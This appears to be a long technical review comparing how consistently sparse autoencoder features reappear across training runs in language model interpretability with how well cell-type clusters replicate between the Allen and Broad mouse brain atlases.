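A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In 512 dimensions, the average absolute cosine between two of them is about 0.035, according to Jedryszek and Crook. The best match among many thousands of random candidates will score higher, but still far below 0.7. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every stability score with the value that random dictionaries would produce on the same measure.

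A match at 0.7 is still far from identity. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.7, one of them is 0.7 times the other plus a part of length 0.71 at right angles to it, and that part accounts for about half of its squared length. Two features that each match a third at this level also need not resemble each other. Their directions can both be about 46 degrees from the third and at right angles to each other. Nearest-neighbour matching could therefore give two unrelated features the same counterpart.

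The 0.7 threshold comes from an experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which added features one at a time from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features to one with 768. Features whose highest decoder cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, which suggests that they contributed something new. Those above 0.7 tended to make it worse, because the combined SAE then added the same information twice. For SAEs trained on Gemma 2, Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4.

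Paulo and Belrose chose a cosine threshold of 0.7 after looking at the cosines in their own SAEs, which fall into a high group and a low group. The average cosine was 0.72 for pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 for pairs on which they disagreed. They also had a language model describe what activates each feature. In a pair with a cosine of 0.75, both descriptions mentioned percent signs. In a pair at 0.44, one feature responded to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation. However, they picked examples above 0.7 for having two good descriptions and examples below it for having one good and one bad, so these illustrative pairs are not evidence for the threshold.

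Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the threshold for a match reduced the share of stable features and increased the share of unstable ones in every SAE design they tested. The ranking of the designs stayed the same, so comparisons between designs are more reliable than the absolute percentages.

### Comparing when features fire

As Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, decoder cosine shows whether two features write in similar directions, but not whether they are active on the same tokens. Researchers can check this by running both SAEs on the same text and comparing the activations. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the activation similarity as

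$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]}}$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the two features' activations on a token and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all tokens. The value is 1 if the activations are always proportional and 0 if the features are never active together. The ordinary correlation coefficient has the same form but first subtracts each feature's average activation. For features that are rarely active, the two measures are usually close.

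Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder cosine and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose every activation points in the same direction but varies in strength. One feature could be active at strengths up to 2 and another at strengths above 2. Both have the same decoder direction, so their decoder cosine is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0.

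Suppose two things always occur together at equal strength, and the model represents them with two directions at right angles. If one feature writes the first direction and another writes the second, the features are always active together, so their activation similarity is 1, but their decoder cosine is 0. Matching on activations alone would treat them as the same feature, although each supplies a part of the reconstruction that the other lacks.

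*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a TopK SAE can learn the correct decoder direction for a feature yet almost never activate it, because other features nearly always score higher. A search by decoder cosine similarity would still count the feature as found.

The two measures also give different results when a feature splits. Suppose one run learns a single feature and another run learns two features with the same direction, each covering half of the original's squared activation. Each of the two has a decoder cosine of 1 with the original but an activation similarity of about 0.71. One-to-one matching can pair only one of them with the original.

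Suvorikova and colleagues compare dictionaries using optimal transport, which can divide a feature among several partners. They weight each feature by its average squared activation, then distribute the weight of one dictionary's features over the other's, sending as much as possible to features with similar activations. In two SAEs trained on a tiny story-writing model, they found a pair of features that both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, almost 99 per cent of the first feature's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55 per cent of the second's weight, a difference that a yes-or-no matching rule would hide.

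### Testing matches by removing features

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matched features have the same effect on the model. Li worked with vision models, which turn each patch of an image into a token, and used the Hungarian algorithm to pair features from different seeds. Li then removed one feature's contribution from every token, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the output changed, and did the same with the matched feature. The error was the squared difference between the two changes divided by the squared size of the first, and a pair passed if its error was at most 0.25.

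As a check, Li made copies of the SAEs that kept every decoder direction but shuffled the encoder rows among the features. All 640 pairs tested failed, even though each had a decoder cosine of exactly 1.

In the three main settings, no pair of features from independently trained SAEs passed unless both its encoder and decoder cosines exceeded 0.7. Even so, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this condition at the middle layer of the vision model DINOv2 failed. Those SAEs had about 550 active features per token, far more than is usual for language models, so the failure rate may not carry over to language models.

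A formula for the error at the layer where the SAE sits helps explain why 0.7 is too low for this purpose. If $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the activation similarity and $r$ the overall strength of the second feature relative to the first, the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Suppose two features are always active together, so $\rho = 1$, but their decoder cosine $c$ is only 0.7. The smallest possible error, reached when $r$ is also 0.7, is 0.51, twice what Li allows. Even with $\rho = 1$ and the best $r$, a pair passes only if $c$ is at least 0.87, which means an angle of at most 30 degrees. Li also fitted a rule to predict passes from the decoder and encoder cosines alone, and its thresholds were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder.

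With these thresholds, the cosines mispredicted only 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li later tried the layer error as a predictor, which mispredicted only 23 to 34 pairs and also beat the cosine rule on a new sample of features. However, one pair consistently passed at the SAE's layer, with an error of 0.18, and failed at the output, with an error of 0.45. Later layers can respond to the part that differs between two features and not to the part they share. Suvorikova and colleagues show that, in the extreme case, two nearly parallel features can have opposite effects on the output.

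### Parameters and new observations

Cosine rules compare the feature vectors two SAEs have learned, whereas MetaNeighbor tests whether a label learned from one dataset carries over to new cells. The closest equivalent to a cosine rule for cells would be to compare the average RNA profiles of two clusters, but differences between laboratories distort those profiles. SAEs trained on the same activations avoid this problem. SAEs trained on different language models have a similar one, because the models' activations do not share a coordinate system, so researchers match features across models by comparing the features' activations on the same text.

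An advantage of comparing weights is that the result doesn't depend on the choice of text, as it does with activation measures. Suvorikova and colleagues found that the average mismatch between the same five SAEs was 2.6 per cent higher on stories about families than on stories about animals.

But weights can be similar for reasons unrelated to what the features detect. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), the SAEs' decoder directions moved so little during training that the finished decoder still had an average matched cosine of 0.895 with its random starting point. Two SAEs that start from the same weights could therefore match well on decoder cosine whatever their features respond to. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this explains why another group found good matches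 between SAEs from neighbouring layers.

Features would be easier to test on new observations than cell clusters, because researchers can run an SAE's encoder on any new text to see which features are active. A clustering algorithm groups the cells it is given but provides no rule for assigning new ones, which is why MetaNeighbor needs its voting step.

MetaNeighbor's one-versus-best score also checks whether the closest cluster matches clearly better than the next closest. Cosine thresholds don't check this, so a feature whose best counterpart has a cosine of 0.75 counts as matched even if another candidate has 0.74. A small change in training could reverse which of the two is the better match.

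## How far cell clusters replicate across laboratories

On 13 December 2023, two teams published separate atlases of the whole adult mouse brain. The Allen Institute's atlas, by Yao and colleagues, is based on whole cells. The Broad Institute's atlas, described in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023), is based on cell nuclei from 92 dissected pieces of tissue. French and colleagues used MetaNeighbor to test how many clusters the two atlases have in common. The figures below come from their February 2025 preprint, and *Nature Communications* published the study in 2026.

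| | Allen Institute | Broad Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Whole cells | Nuclei |
| Mice | 317 | 55 |
| Profiles kept | About 4.0 million | About 4.4 million |
| Rule for keeping two clusters separate | At least eight genes that differ sharply | At least three marker genes in each direction |
| Clusters | 5,322 | 5,030 |
| Size of largest cluster | 264,669 | 552,018 |
| Share of profiles in the ten largest clusters | 28.9% | 52.4% |

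Like the Allen team, the Broad team split its groups repeatedly until a stopping rule applied. The rule required a marker gene to be active in less than 10 per cent of the cells in one cluster and in a share of the other that was at least 20 per cent higher. The software applied this test only to clusters split from the same parent group, so it could not merge similar clusters on different branches. Langlieb and colleagues count 4,998 clusters, while French and colleagues and the Allen Institute give 5,030.

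Both teams used mice of the inbred strain C57BL/6J and sequencing kits from 10x Genomics, so the comparison cannot test whether clusters replicate across mouse strains or kits from different companies. The division between cells and nuclei is also not quite complete. Yao and colleagues had too few cells of some midbrain and hindbrain types, so they added 1,687 nuclei, which belong to 33 of their clusters.

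The Broad team sampled more of the thalamus, midbrain, brainstem and cerebellum, while the Allen team sampled more of the hypothalamus and cortex. Even so, the number of clusters in each region had a rank correlation of 0.91 between the atlases, higher than the 0.71 for the number of cells. The two laboratories therefore agree fairly well on which regions have many kinds of cell, though this doesn't show that they found the same kinds.

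### Scores against all cells and against close neighbours

French and colleagues ran MetaNeighbor on all 10,352 clusters, using 3,534 highly variable genes. Almost every cluster had a counterpart with a one-versus-all AUROC above 0.95. But the one-versus-best score, which they call "best-vs-next", averaged only 0.598 with Allen clusters as the reference and 0.627 with Broad clusters.

The size of the atlases explains how both results can be true. Suppose an Allen cluster has a counterpart among the Broad nuclei with an AUROC of 0.95. An average nucleus in that counterpart then scores higher than 95 per cent of the nuclei outside it. In an atlas of 4.4 million nuclei, the other 5 per cent is about 220,000 nuclei, while a typical cluster has around a hundred. Even at 0.99, about 44,000 nuclei from other clusters would score higher than the average nucleus in the right one. A score above 0.95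 therefore places a cluster in the right part of the taxonomy, but hundreds of other clusters could still be candidates for the match.

A one-versus-best score of 0.6 means that a cell from the best-matching cluster outranks a cell from the second-best match six times in ten, compared with five times in ten by chance. Even this small advantage may be slightly overstated, because the software uses the same cell scores to choose the best match and to test it, which tends to push the result above 0.5.

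The results varied with cluster size. The margin between the two closest matches was statistically significant for 36.4 per cent of reference clusters with more than 100 cells, compared with 25.9 per cent of smaller ones. Significance depends partly on the number of cells tested, so a significant difference between two large clusters can still be small.

The gap between the two scores has at least two explanations. The clusters may be real types whose differences are too slight to detect when nuclei are measured instead of whole cells, or the laboratories may have divided the same varied population in different places. French and colleagues suggest that many of the small clusters may come from dividing the cells into too many groups, because of technical faults or random variation in gene activity. They agree with John Ngai, director of the US BRAIN Initiative, that each cluster is a hypothesis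 to be tested.

### The 2,009 reciprocal pairs

French and colleagues found 2,009 reciprocal best matches between the Allen and Broad atlases, some of which would arise by chance. The matches cover 38 per cent of the Allen clusters and 40 per cent of the Broad clusters, leaving more than 3,000 clusters in each atlas without a reciprocal match. In the earlier test on interneurons, 24 of 45 subtypes replicated, but that test used a looser rule that also accepted any score of at least 0.95. Almost every cluster in the whole-brain atlases would have passed that rule.

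The results look better when French and colleagues count cells instead of clusters. The reciprocal pairs contain 50.2 per cent of the Allen cells and 76.2 per cent of the Broad nuclei. However, a few very common types have a large effect on these percentages, since ten clusters hold more than half of the nuclei. The percentage of clusters matched is more relevant to whether another study would find the same list of types.

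Matched clusters were not consistently larger than unmatched ones. In the Broad atlas, matched clusters had a median of 95 nuclei, compared with 70 for the rest, but in the Allen atlas the medians were 106 cells for matched clusters and 134 for the rest. The two clusters in a matched pair tended to be similar in size, with a rank correlation of 0.51.

Even the matched clusters are hard to tell from their neighbours. Their one-versus-best scores averaged just over 0.65, below the Gillis lab's rule of thumb of 0.7 for a replicated cluster. Stricter thresholds left a high-confidence set of 612 pairs, about 12 per cent of the clusters in each atlas. French and colleagues also tried merging clusters, in case one laboratory had split groups that the other had left whole, but this produced only slightly more reciprocal matches. Unequal splitting is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the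 mismatch.

### Marker genes

Each team published a list of marker genes for every cluster, with a median of four genes per list. French and colleagues first tested each list within its own atlas. They ranked all the cells by the average activity of a cluster's markers and checked whether that cluster's own cells were near the top. The average AUROC was 0.945 in the Allen atlas and 0.926 in the Broad atlas, but only about 300 clusters in each atlas scored highest on their own markers.

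When French and colleagues compared each cluster only with the other cluster that scored highest on its markers, the average AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.28. The average was well below the 0.5 expected from guessing because they chose the comparison cluster for its high score. Still, a researcher who selects cells by these markers will often collect more of a neighbouring type than of the intended one.

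The test is somewhat unfair to the Broad markers. Langlieb and colleagues chose theirs to work in combination. They found defining sets for 93 per cent of clusters, and a median of three genes was enough. French and colleagues averaged the markers instead, so a cell with one marker at a very high level and none of the others can score higher than a cell with all of them at a moderate level. French and colleagues also left out the more relaxed lists that Langlieb and colleagues published for clusters that are hard to separate from their closest neighbours.

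Marker genes replicated no better between the atlases. After correction for all the pairwise comparisons, only 30 pairs of clusters shared significantly more markers than expected. A looser correction raised this to 1,826 pairs. French and colleagues also selected new markers that worked in both atlases, but four of these genes per cluster separated fewer than 6 per cent of clusters from their closest neighbour with an AUROC above 0.95.

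### Cerebellum and hypothalamus

Agreement between the atlases varied greatly across brain regions. To map it, French and colleagues used MERFISH data from the Allen atlas. MERFISH is a microscope technique that counts the RNA of a few hundred chosen genes in slices of brain, so researchers know where each cell was. The team compared each of 4.3 million cells with the average profiles of the clusters in both atlases and assigned it to the closest cluster in each atlas if the correlation was high enough. They could assign 3.9 million cells to an Allen cluster but only 2.0 million to a Broad cluster.

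For 768,245 cells, the two assigned clusters formed a reciprocal pair. These cells were unusually common in the cerebellum and scarce in the middle layers of the cortex. Two pairs of cerebellar clusters, one of granule cells and one of inhibitory neurons, accounted for 28 per cent of these cells. In the two atlases themselves, cells from the cerebellum and hippocampal formation were more likely than average to belong to matched clusters, while cells from the hypothalamus were less likely.

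French and colleagues suggest two reasons for the good results in the cerebellum. Granule cells use a limited range of genes, so clustering software has little basis for splitting them. They are also small, so the nucleus contains a larger share of their RNA, and a cell and a nucleus look more alike. The hypothalamus, by contrast, has a great variety of neurons. Yao and colleagues observe that the lower part of the brain, which includes the hypothalamus, has many closely related types, while the upper part has fewer, more distinct ones.

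Agreement also tended to be lower in MERFISH slices with a greater variety of clusters (rank correlation −0.56). The correlation was stronger (−0.71) with the difference between the numbers of Allen and Broad clusters detected in a slice, so variety probably doesn't fully explain the lower agreement. Findings from the midbrain also suggest this. Langlieb and colleagues found more cell types there than in any other major region, yet French and colleagues found that several classes of midbrain neuron had more reciprocal matches than expected.

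### Mappings from three companion studies

Three other teams had used integration software to link their own data to the Allen clusters and had published the results alongside the atlases. French and colleagues collected these mappings to see whether the same clusters appeared repeatedly.

Liu and colleagues measured DNA methylation, chemical marks that help control which genes a cell can use. They linked 87.7 per cent of the Allen clusters to at least one of their 4,673 groups, but most links were ambiguous, and only 145 pairs were one-to-one. Zu and colleagues measured which stretches of DNA were open for use. The best matches for their 1,482 populations covered only 19.5 per cent of the Allen clusters. In a typical population, only 20.7 per cent of the cells were assigned to the best-matched cluster. Winter and colleagues sequenced the RNA of neurons that send fibres to the spinal cord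 and sorted them into 76 types. These corresponded to 291 Allen clusters, with no one-to-one matches.

Only 32 clusters appeared in all three mappings, fewer than the 49 or so expected by chance. The shortfall is less serious than it sounds because the spinal study covered a narrow set of neurons and the second study linked its populations to relatively few clusters. Without the spinal study, the other two mappings shared 934 clusters, compared with 889 expected by chance, a real but small excess.

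French and colleagues then checked whether the clusters in these mappings were more likely than average to be in a reciprocal pair. About 38 per cent of all Allen clusters are in one. The share was 54.3 per cent among clusters that Winter and colleagues had linked to spinal neurons, 44.4 per cent among those linked to the populations of Zu and colleagues, and 36 per cent among those in the methylation study. The methylation study linked so many clusters that its share could hardly have been far from 38 per cent.

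Methylation and open DNA are different measurements from RNA, so a clear match would have been strong evidence for a cluster. An unclear match is harder to interpret because it may result from problems with the clusters, problems with the integration software, or measurements too coarse to distinguish neighbouring types.

### Location and other genes

MetaNeighbor used only gene activity, so French and colleagues could use the cells' locations as a separate check. Each laboratory had recorded which part of the brain each sample came from, and they translated these records into 19 common regions. In 80.8 per cent of the reciprocal pairs, the region that supplied the most cells to each cluster was the same in both atlases. For 972 pairs matched by the Allen marker genes instead, the figure was 31.6 per cent.

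Paired clusters can easily agree on region, because regions are large and a cluster's next-closest match may well come from the same one. Agreement was weaker for pairs with cells from two or more regions, of which 45.6 per cent matched on the top two regions.

For a finer test, French and colleagues used the MERFISH cells to calculate the central position of each cluster and then the distance between the two centres in each pair. The distance averaged 0.43 mm. For scale, the Allen team's 59 slices, spaced 0.2 mm apart, cover about 12 mm of the brain from front to back. Clusters were 0.95 mm on average from their second-best MetaNeighbor match, and clusters paired by their markers were 3.12 mm apart. A cluster's best match therefore tends to be nearer to it in the brain than its second-best match, which is encouraging given how poorly the one-versus-best scores separated the two.

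The distances are not fully independent evidence, however, because French and colleagues assigned the MERFISH cells to clusters by their RNA. If two clusters have very similar RNA profiles, many of the same MERFISH cells will fit both, and the clusters' centres will be close together for that reason alone. The dissection records do not have this problem. Yao and colleagues also took cell positions into account when finalising their taxonomy, although French and colleagues describe the spatial data as independent of the clustering.

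French and colleagues also tested genes that MetaNeighbor had not used. For each of 17,450 genes, they compared its pattern of activity across the 2,009 clusters in the two atlases. The average rank correlation was 0.357. On average, a gene's activity correlated more strongly with its own activity in the other atlas than with that of 94.9 per cent of other genes. This confirms that the cluster pairs are broadly right, but it is weaker evidence about fine distinctions. Many genes differ mainly between large groups of cells, so replacing each cluster's partner with a close neighbour might have changed the result very little.

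### Further mouse datasets

If the reciprocal pairs are more reliable than other clusters, new data should match them more often. French and colleagues tested this by scoring clusters from further studies against stored profiles from each atlas. Across ten additional mouse datasets of 4,000 to 385,000 cells, an average of 74.3 per cent of clusters had a member of a reciprocal pair as their best match in at least one of the two atlases.

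If a cluster's best match were picked at random, it would be a reciprocal cluster 38 per cent of the time in the Allen atlas and 40 per cent in the Broad atlas. If the two picks were independent, at least one would be reciprocal about 63 per cent of the time. The observed 74.3 per cent is only about 11 percentage points above this chance level.

French and colleagues also give odds ratios, which compare the odds of landing on a reciprocal cluster with the odds expected by chance. The median was 1.91 for the Broad profiles, which corresponds to a rise from 40 to about 56 per cent, but only 1.16 for the Allen profiles, a rise from 38 to about 41 per cent. With the Broad profiles, the median also varied by sequencing method, from 2.59 for datasets of nuclei to 1.72 for datasets of whole cells. The regional pattern also reappeared, with 71 per cent of cells from the cerebellum belonging to replicable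 clusters and only 21 per cent of those from the hypothalamus.

Another dataset came from BARseq, a method that reads RNA directly in brain slices. It covers only 109 genes in about 1.26 million cells, sorted into 135 clusters. When matched to the Broad profiles, 88 of these clusters had a reciprocal cluster as their best match, clearly more than expected by chance. When matched to the Allen profiles, 54 did, about as many as expected by chance. Forty-one clusters had reciprocal clusters as their best matches in both atlases. French and colleagues compared where the cells in these 41 clusters lay in the brain and found good agreement for all but one cluster.

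### Other species

The same test on 19 datasets from 16 other species, from humans to spiders, gave similar overall figures. On average, 74.6 per cent of clusters had a best match that belonged to a reciprocal pair in at least one atlas. The median odds ratio was 1.97 for the Broad profiles and 1.06 for the Allen profiles, which is almost no effect. As expected, match scores fell with evolutionary distance from the mouse, with a correlation of −0.89.

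By a stricter count, only 215 of 1,192 clusters from other species had best matches in the two atlases that were also each other's best match. French and colleagues then removed cases in which the labels disagreed about the broad type of cell, which left 104, or about 9 per cent of the original clusters. This step removed more than half of the matches, although different labelling habits may explain some of the disagreements. The types that recurred in at least four species included microglia (the brain's immune cells), certain clusters of oligodendrocytes (the cells that insulate nerve fibres), and two kinds of interneuron, chandelier cells and Lamp5 cells.

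A cluster that replicates well may still contain finer groups. Both mouse atlases, for example, have a single microglia cluster, and it matches well across species. But studies of human nuclei have found several microglia clusters, including in people without brain disease, so French and colleagues suggest that mice may also have finer groups.

At a coarser level, agreement between species is much better. *The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass*, a September 2026 study by French, Suresh, Gillis and others, compares interneurons from mice with those from humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. The researchers first selected mouse clusters that replicated across eight Allen and Broad datasets, then used the one-versus-best score to match them with nine primate subclasses. All nine had counterparts in the mouse. This success rate partly reflects selection, because the researchers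 excluded mouse clusters whose average score was below 0.60.

The Pax6 subclass appears in primate atlases but not in mouse ones, yet it does not appear to be new in primates. Its best mouse match was nearly all the clusters labelled Sncg, together with some labelled Lamp5 and Vip. The primate subclass called Sncg was closest to a different set of mouse clusters, mostly labelled Vip, and that match was weak.

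The confusion came from naming subclasses after single genes. *Sncg* is a good marker for the mouse subclass of that name, but in primates the gene is more active in another branch of interneurons, which comes from a different part of the embryonic brain. Matching subclasses by name would have produced both a false difference between species and a false match. Sets of ten or more markers were much more consistent between species.

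### A consensus taxonomy from the two atlases

In 2025, the Allen Institute merged the two mouse atlases into the consensus taxonomy of 6,721 clusters. It first applied the Allen atlas's quality checks to both datasets. According to the Allen Institute's *Consensus Whole Mouse Brain #1*, this left 3,915,432 Allen cells and 3,736,281 Broad nuclei, about 15 per cent fewer nuclei than in the original Broad atlas.

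The Institute then used scVI, a neural network that represents each cell as a short list of numbers and is designed to remove technical differences between datasets. It trained scVI on a selection of cells from each original cluster so that common types and heavily sampled regions would not dominate, and then placed the remaining cells in the same reduced space. It clustered all the cells using the repeated-splitting method from the Allen atlas, first across the whole brain and then within smaller groups.

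The new total is not enough to determine how many of the original clusters survived. If the Institute had merged the 2,009 reciprocal pairs and kept every other cluster, it would have ended up with 8,343 clusters. The actual total is 1,622 lower, even though a larger dataset can support finer divisions. Many clusters without a reciprocal partner must therefore have been absorbed into others or had their boundaries changed, but we can't tell from the total which ones, or how many of the 2,009 pairs remained intact.

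The consensus gives researchers a common set of labels for both datasets, but it is not a second replication. According to the Allen Institute's *Consensus Whole Mouse Brain single cell/nucleus transcriptomes*, the release reuses the gene measurements from the earlier Allen atlas and adds those from the Broad Institute. It contains no new sample of cells that researchers could use to test the results from the first two datasets.

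Joint clustering, like other uses of data integration, is also partly circular because scVI brings cells and nuclei together before the clustering starts. The original cluster labels also influenced the result, since the Institute used them to choose the training cells. A fairer test would cluster a third dataset without using either atlas before comparing the results.

The Allen Institute's 2026 taxonomy of the developing mouse visual cortex provides a partial comparison of this kind. It sorts 568,654 cells from mice ranging from embryos to adults into 40 subclasses and 714 subclusters. The Institute describes the subclasses as broadly consistent with both whole-brain atlases, but makes no such claim for the subclusters.

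## How far feature dictionaries agree across random seeds

A mismatch between the two mouse atlases could have many causes. SAE researchers can isolate one cause by training dictionaries that differ only in their random starting weights, so any disagreement between the dictionaries must come from those weights.

### Two to nine runs on Pythia

Most later work on the subject starts from an experiment of this kind that Paulo and Belrose published in January 2025. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. The SAEs learned to reconstruct the output of the sixth layer's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens of Pythia's own training text, in the same order.

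Only 42 per cent of the features were shared under the strict rule, which tests both the encoder and the decoder directions. On an MLP in Llama 3 8B, a model about 50 times larger, the share was 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,000 features. Within Pythia, agreement was about the same across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer. A blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where both authors work, reports about 53 per cent for the same kind of experiment. The exact share varies, but in each case a large part of each dictionary has no close counterpart in the other.

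Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and compared all 36 pairs. They took each SAE in turn as the base and counted the features that had no counterpart in any of the others. These features made up 58 per cent of the dictionary with two SAEs and about 35 per cent with nine. The share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that falls to zero.

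Some features must reappear in most runs and many others in almost none, because 35 per cent were missing from all eight other runs. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of turning up in any other run, only about 1 per cent would have been missing from all eight.

Some of the unshared features were still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose measured how interpretable a feature was by having a language model describe it, then testing whether the description could predict which of 200 text passages activated it. Half of the passages activated the feature, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the descriptions scored above 0.8. Features that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well.

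For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The Hungarian algorithm paired it with a feature in the other SAE that responded to characters inside longer words, with a cosine of only 0.10. This pair shows that a researcher with a single SAE can miss a feature that is easy to interpret, but Paulo and Belrose chose it for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

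### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Nine runs are too few to measure how often a particular feature reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. The residual stream is the running total to which each part of a language model adds its output. Each SAE had 16,384 features, 64 of which were active on each token. They trained every SAE on the same billion tokens in the same order.

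When features were matched by decoder cosine alone, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs on average. Fifty-two per cent of features were stable (found in at least 95 per cent of the runs) and 10 per cent were unstable (found in at most 5 per cent). The remaining 38 per cent must therefore have reappeared in roughly 60 per cent of the other runs on average.

These shares vary with the model and the layer. For dictionaries of the same size, 34 per cent of features were stable and 22 per cent unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2, compared with 48 and 3 per cent at layer 10. At layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, 68 per cent were stable and 0.5 per cent unstable. The same comparison gives 45 per cent stable and 8 per cent unstable at layer 7 of GPT-2, so a gap of a few points between two settings may mean little.

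Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features dropped early on and then levelled off near 8 per cent, not much below the 10 per cent they found after 1 billion tokens. The share of stable features kept rising, but more and more slowly. Longer training would therefore probably not eliminate the unstable features.

Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. Typical ones responded to words that begin with "wr" or contain "cran", while typical stable features responded to phrases such as "no longer" or "so as to". Among features whose descriptions predicted their activity well, the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable features.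 The word "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent and 32 per cent, respectively. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the descriptions of 100 features, half of them stable, it correctly classified 88 as stable or unstable.

The Supreme Court feature does not fit this pattern very well, but Paulo and Belrose's unshared group is much broader. It includes every feature that had no counterpart in one other SAE, and some of these may reappear in many other runs.

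### Removing stable and unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues next tested how much each group contributes to the SAE's reconstruction. They measured this by explained variance, the share of variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces. They set randomly selected features to zero, recalculated the explained variance, and repeated this ten times for each number of features removed.

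Since unstable features are active less often, the researchers removed four of them for every stable feature. Removing the unstable features still lowered the explained variance only slightly, and far less than removing the stable ones did. When the researchers put the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2, removing stable features also worsened its next-token predictions much more than removing unstable ones.

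The four-to-one ratio favored the unstable features. Stable features are active about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, so four unstable features are together active on more tokens than one stable feature. The stable group also contains more features with very strong activations, which probably explains part of the difference.

The stable features in a dictionary therefore account for most of the reconstruction, and a researcher who wants a broad description of a layer loses little by ignoring the rest. But the test measures average effects over ordinary text, so a feature active on one token in a thousand could matter a great deal on that token but barely change the average.

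### A control with an untrained network

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether SAEs agree equally well on activations with no learned structure by training them with the same settings on a copy of GPT-2 that still had its random starting weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, and most features were unstable over a wide range of cosine thresholds. Features from different SAEs therefore do not easily reach a cosine of 0.7, and the agreement on the trained GPT-2 must depend on structure that the model acquired in training.

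Automatic descriptions revealed the difference much less clearly, because features from the untrained network could still get high scores for how well their descriptions predicted their activity. For instance, a feature in an untrained network may respond reliably to a particular word, which makes it easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, 2026) reports the same problem and recommends routine comparisons with randomised networks.

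### Why 30, 42 and 75 per cent are compatible

The three percentages from the two studies all estimate how likely a feature from one run is to have a counterpart in another. Viewed on their own, they seem to conflict, but they come from quite different settings.

| | Llama 3 8B | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Paulo and Belrose | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| Features with a counterpart | 30% | 42% | About 75% |
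| Activations | MLP | Sixth MLP | Residual stream, layer 7 |
| Dictionary size | 131,000 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Encoder cosine of at least 0.7 | Required | Required | Not required |
| Two features may share a counterpart | No | No | Yes |

The matching rule probably accounts for much of the gap. Jedryszek and Crook applied a loose rule, based on decoder cosine alone, and a strict rule to the same TopK SAEs, which they trained on Pythia-70M, an even smaller model. In one set of SAEs, about half of the features had a counterpart under the loose rule and about 35 per cent under the strict rule. In another set, the shares were just under 10 per cent and under 2 per cent. The strict rule can therefore lower the figure by about a third or by much more, so no fixed correction converts one percentage into the other.

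Both studies found that allowing two features to share a counterpart changes the results very little, so the encoder requirement is what mainly affects them.

The GPT-2 dictionaries were also smaller, and smaller dictionaries tend to agree better. Other differences work in the opposite direction. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs for Pythia had eight times as much training data, which should have raised their agreement. Paulo and Belrose also found that on GPT-2, SAEs agreed better on MLP outputs than on the residual stream, but Gerasimov and colleagues used the residual stream and still got the highest figure.

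The same caution applies to features that fail to reappear. Paulo and Belrose found that 35 per cent of features appeared in only one of nine runs, while Gerasimov and colleagues classed 10 per cent as unstable. Paulo and Belrose's figure would almost certainly be lower without the encoder requirement.

### The case for making consistency a priority

In *Position*, the 2025 preprint of their 2026 paper, Song, Muhamed and colleagues accept that disagreement between runs is a serious problem. They argue that it is not inevitable and that researchers should treat consistency as a goal when they design and train SAEs.

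One argument for seeking consistent features is that describing thousands of them takes a lot of work, and researchers have to redo most of it if the next run produces different features. Another is that many uses of SAEs already assume consistency. For example, a researcher who removes a feature to make a model forget something assumes that the feature is well defined. Consistency also matters when a company trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the dictionary. Outsiders cannot check the features against the data, but they can have more confidence in features that appear in several runs.

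Song and colleagues respond to several objections to the view that dictionaries should agree across runs. One objection, which Paulo and Belrose's conclusion suggests, is that a dictionary is only a practical tool and need not be unique. Song and colleagues reply that a tool is more useful if its parts stay the same from one run to the next. Another objection is that features from a single run are good enough for exploring a model. They agree, but say that claims about cause and effect or about a model's safety need features whose stability has been measured. A third is that the larger mechanisms that features form matter more than the features themselves. They answer that a mechanism is hard to verify if its components change with each run.

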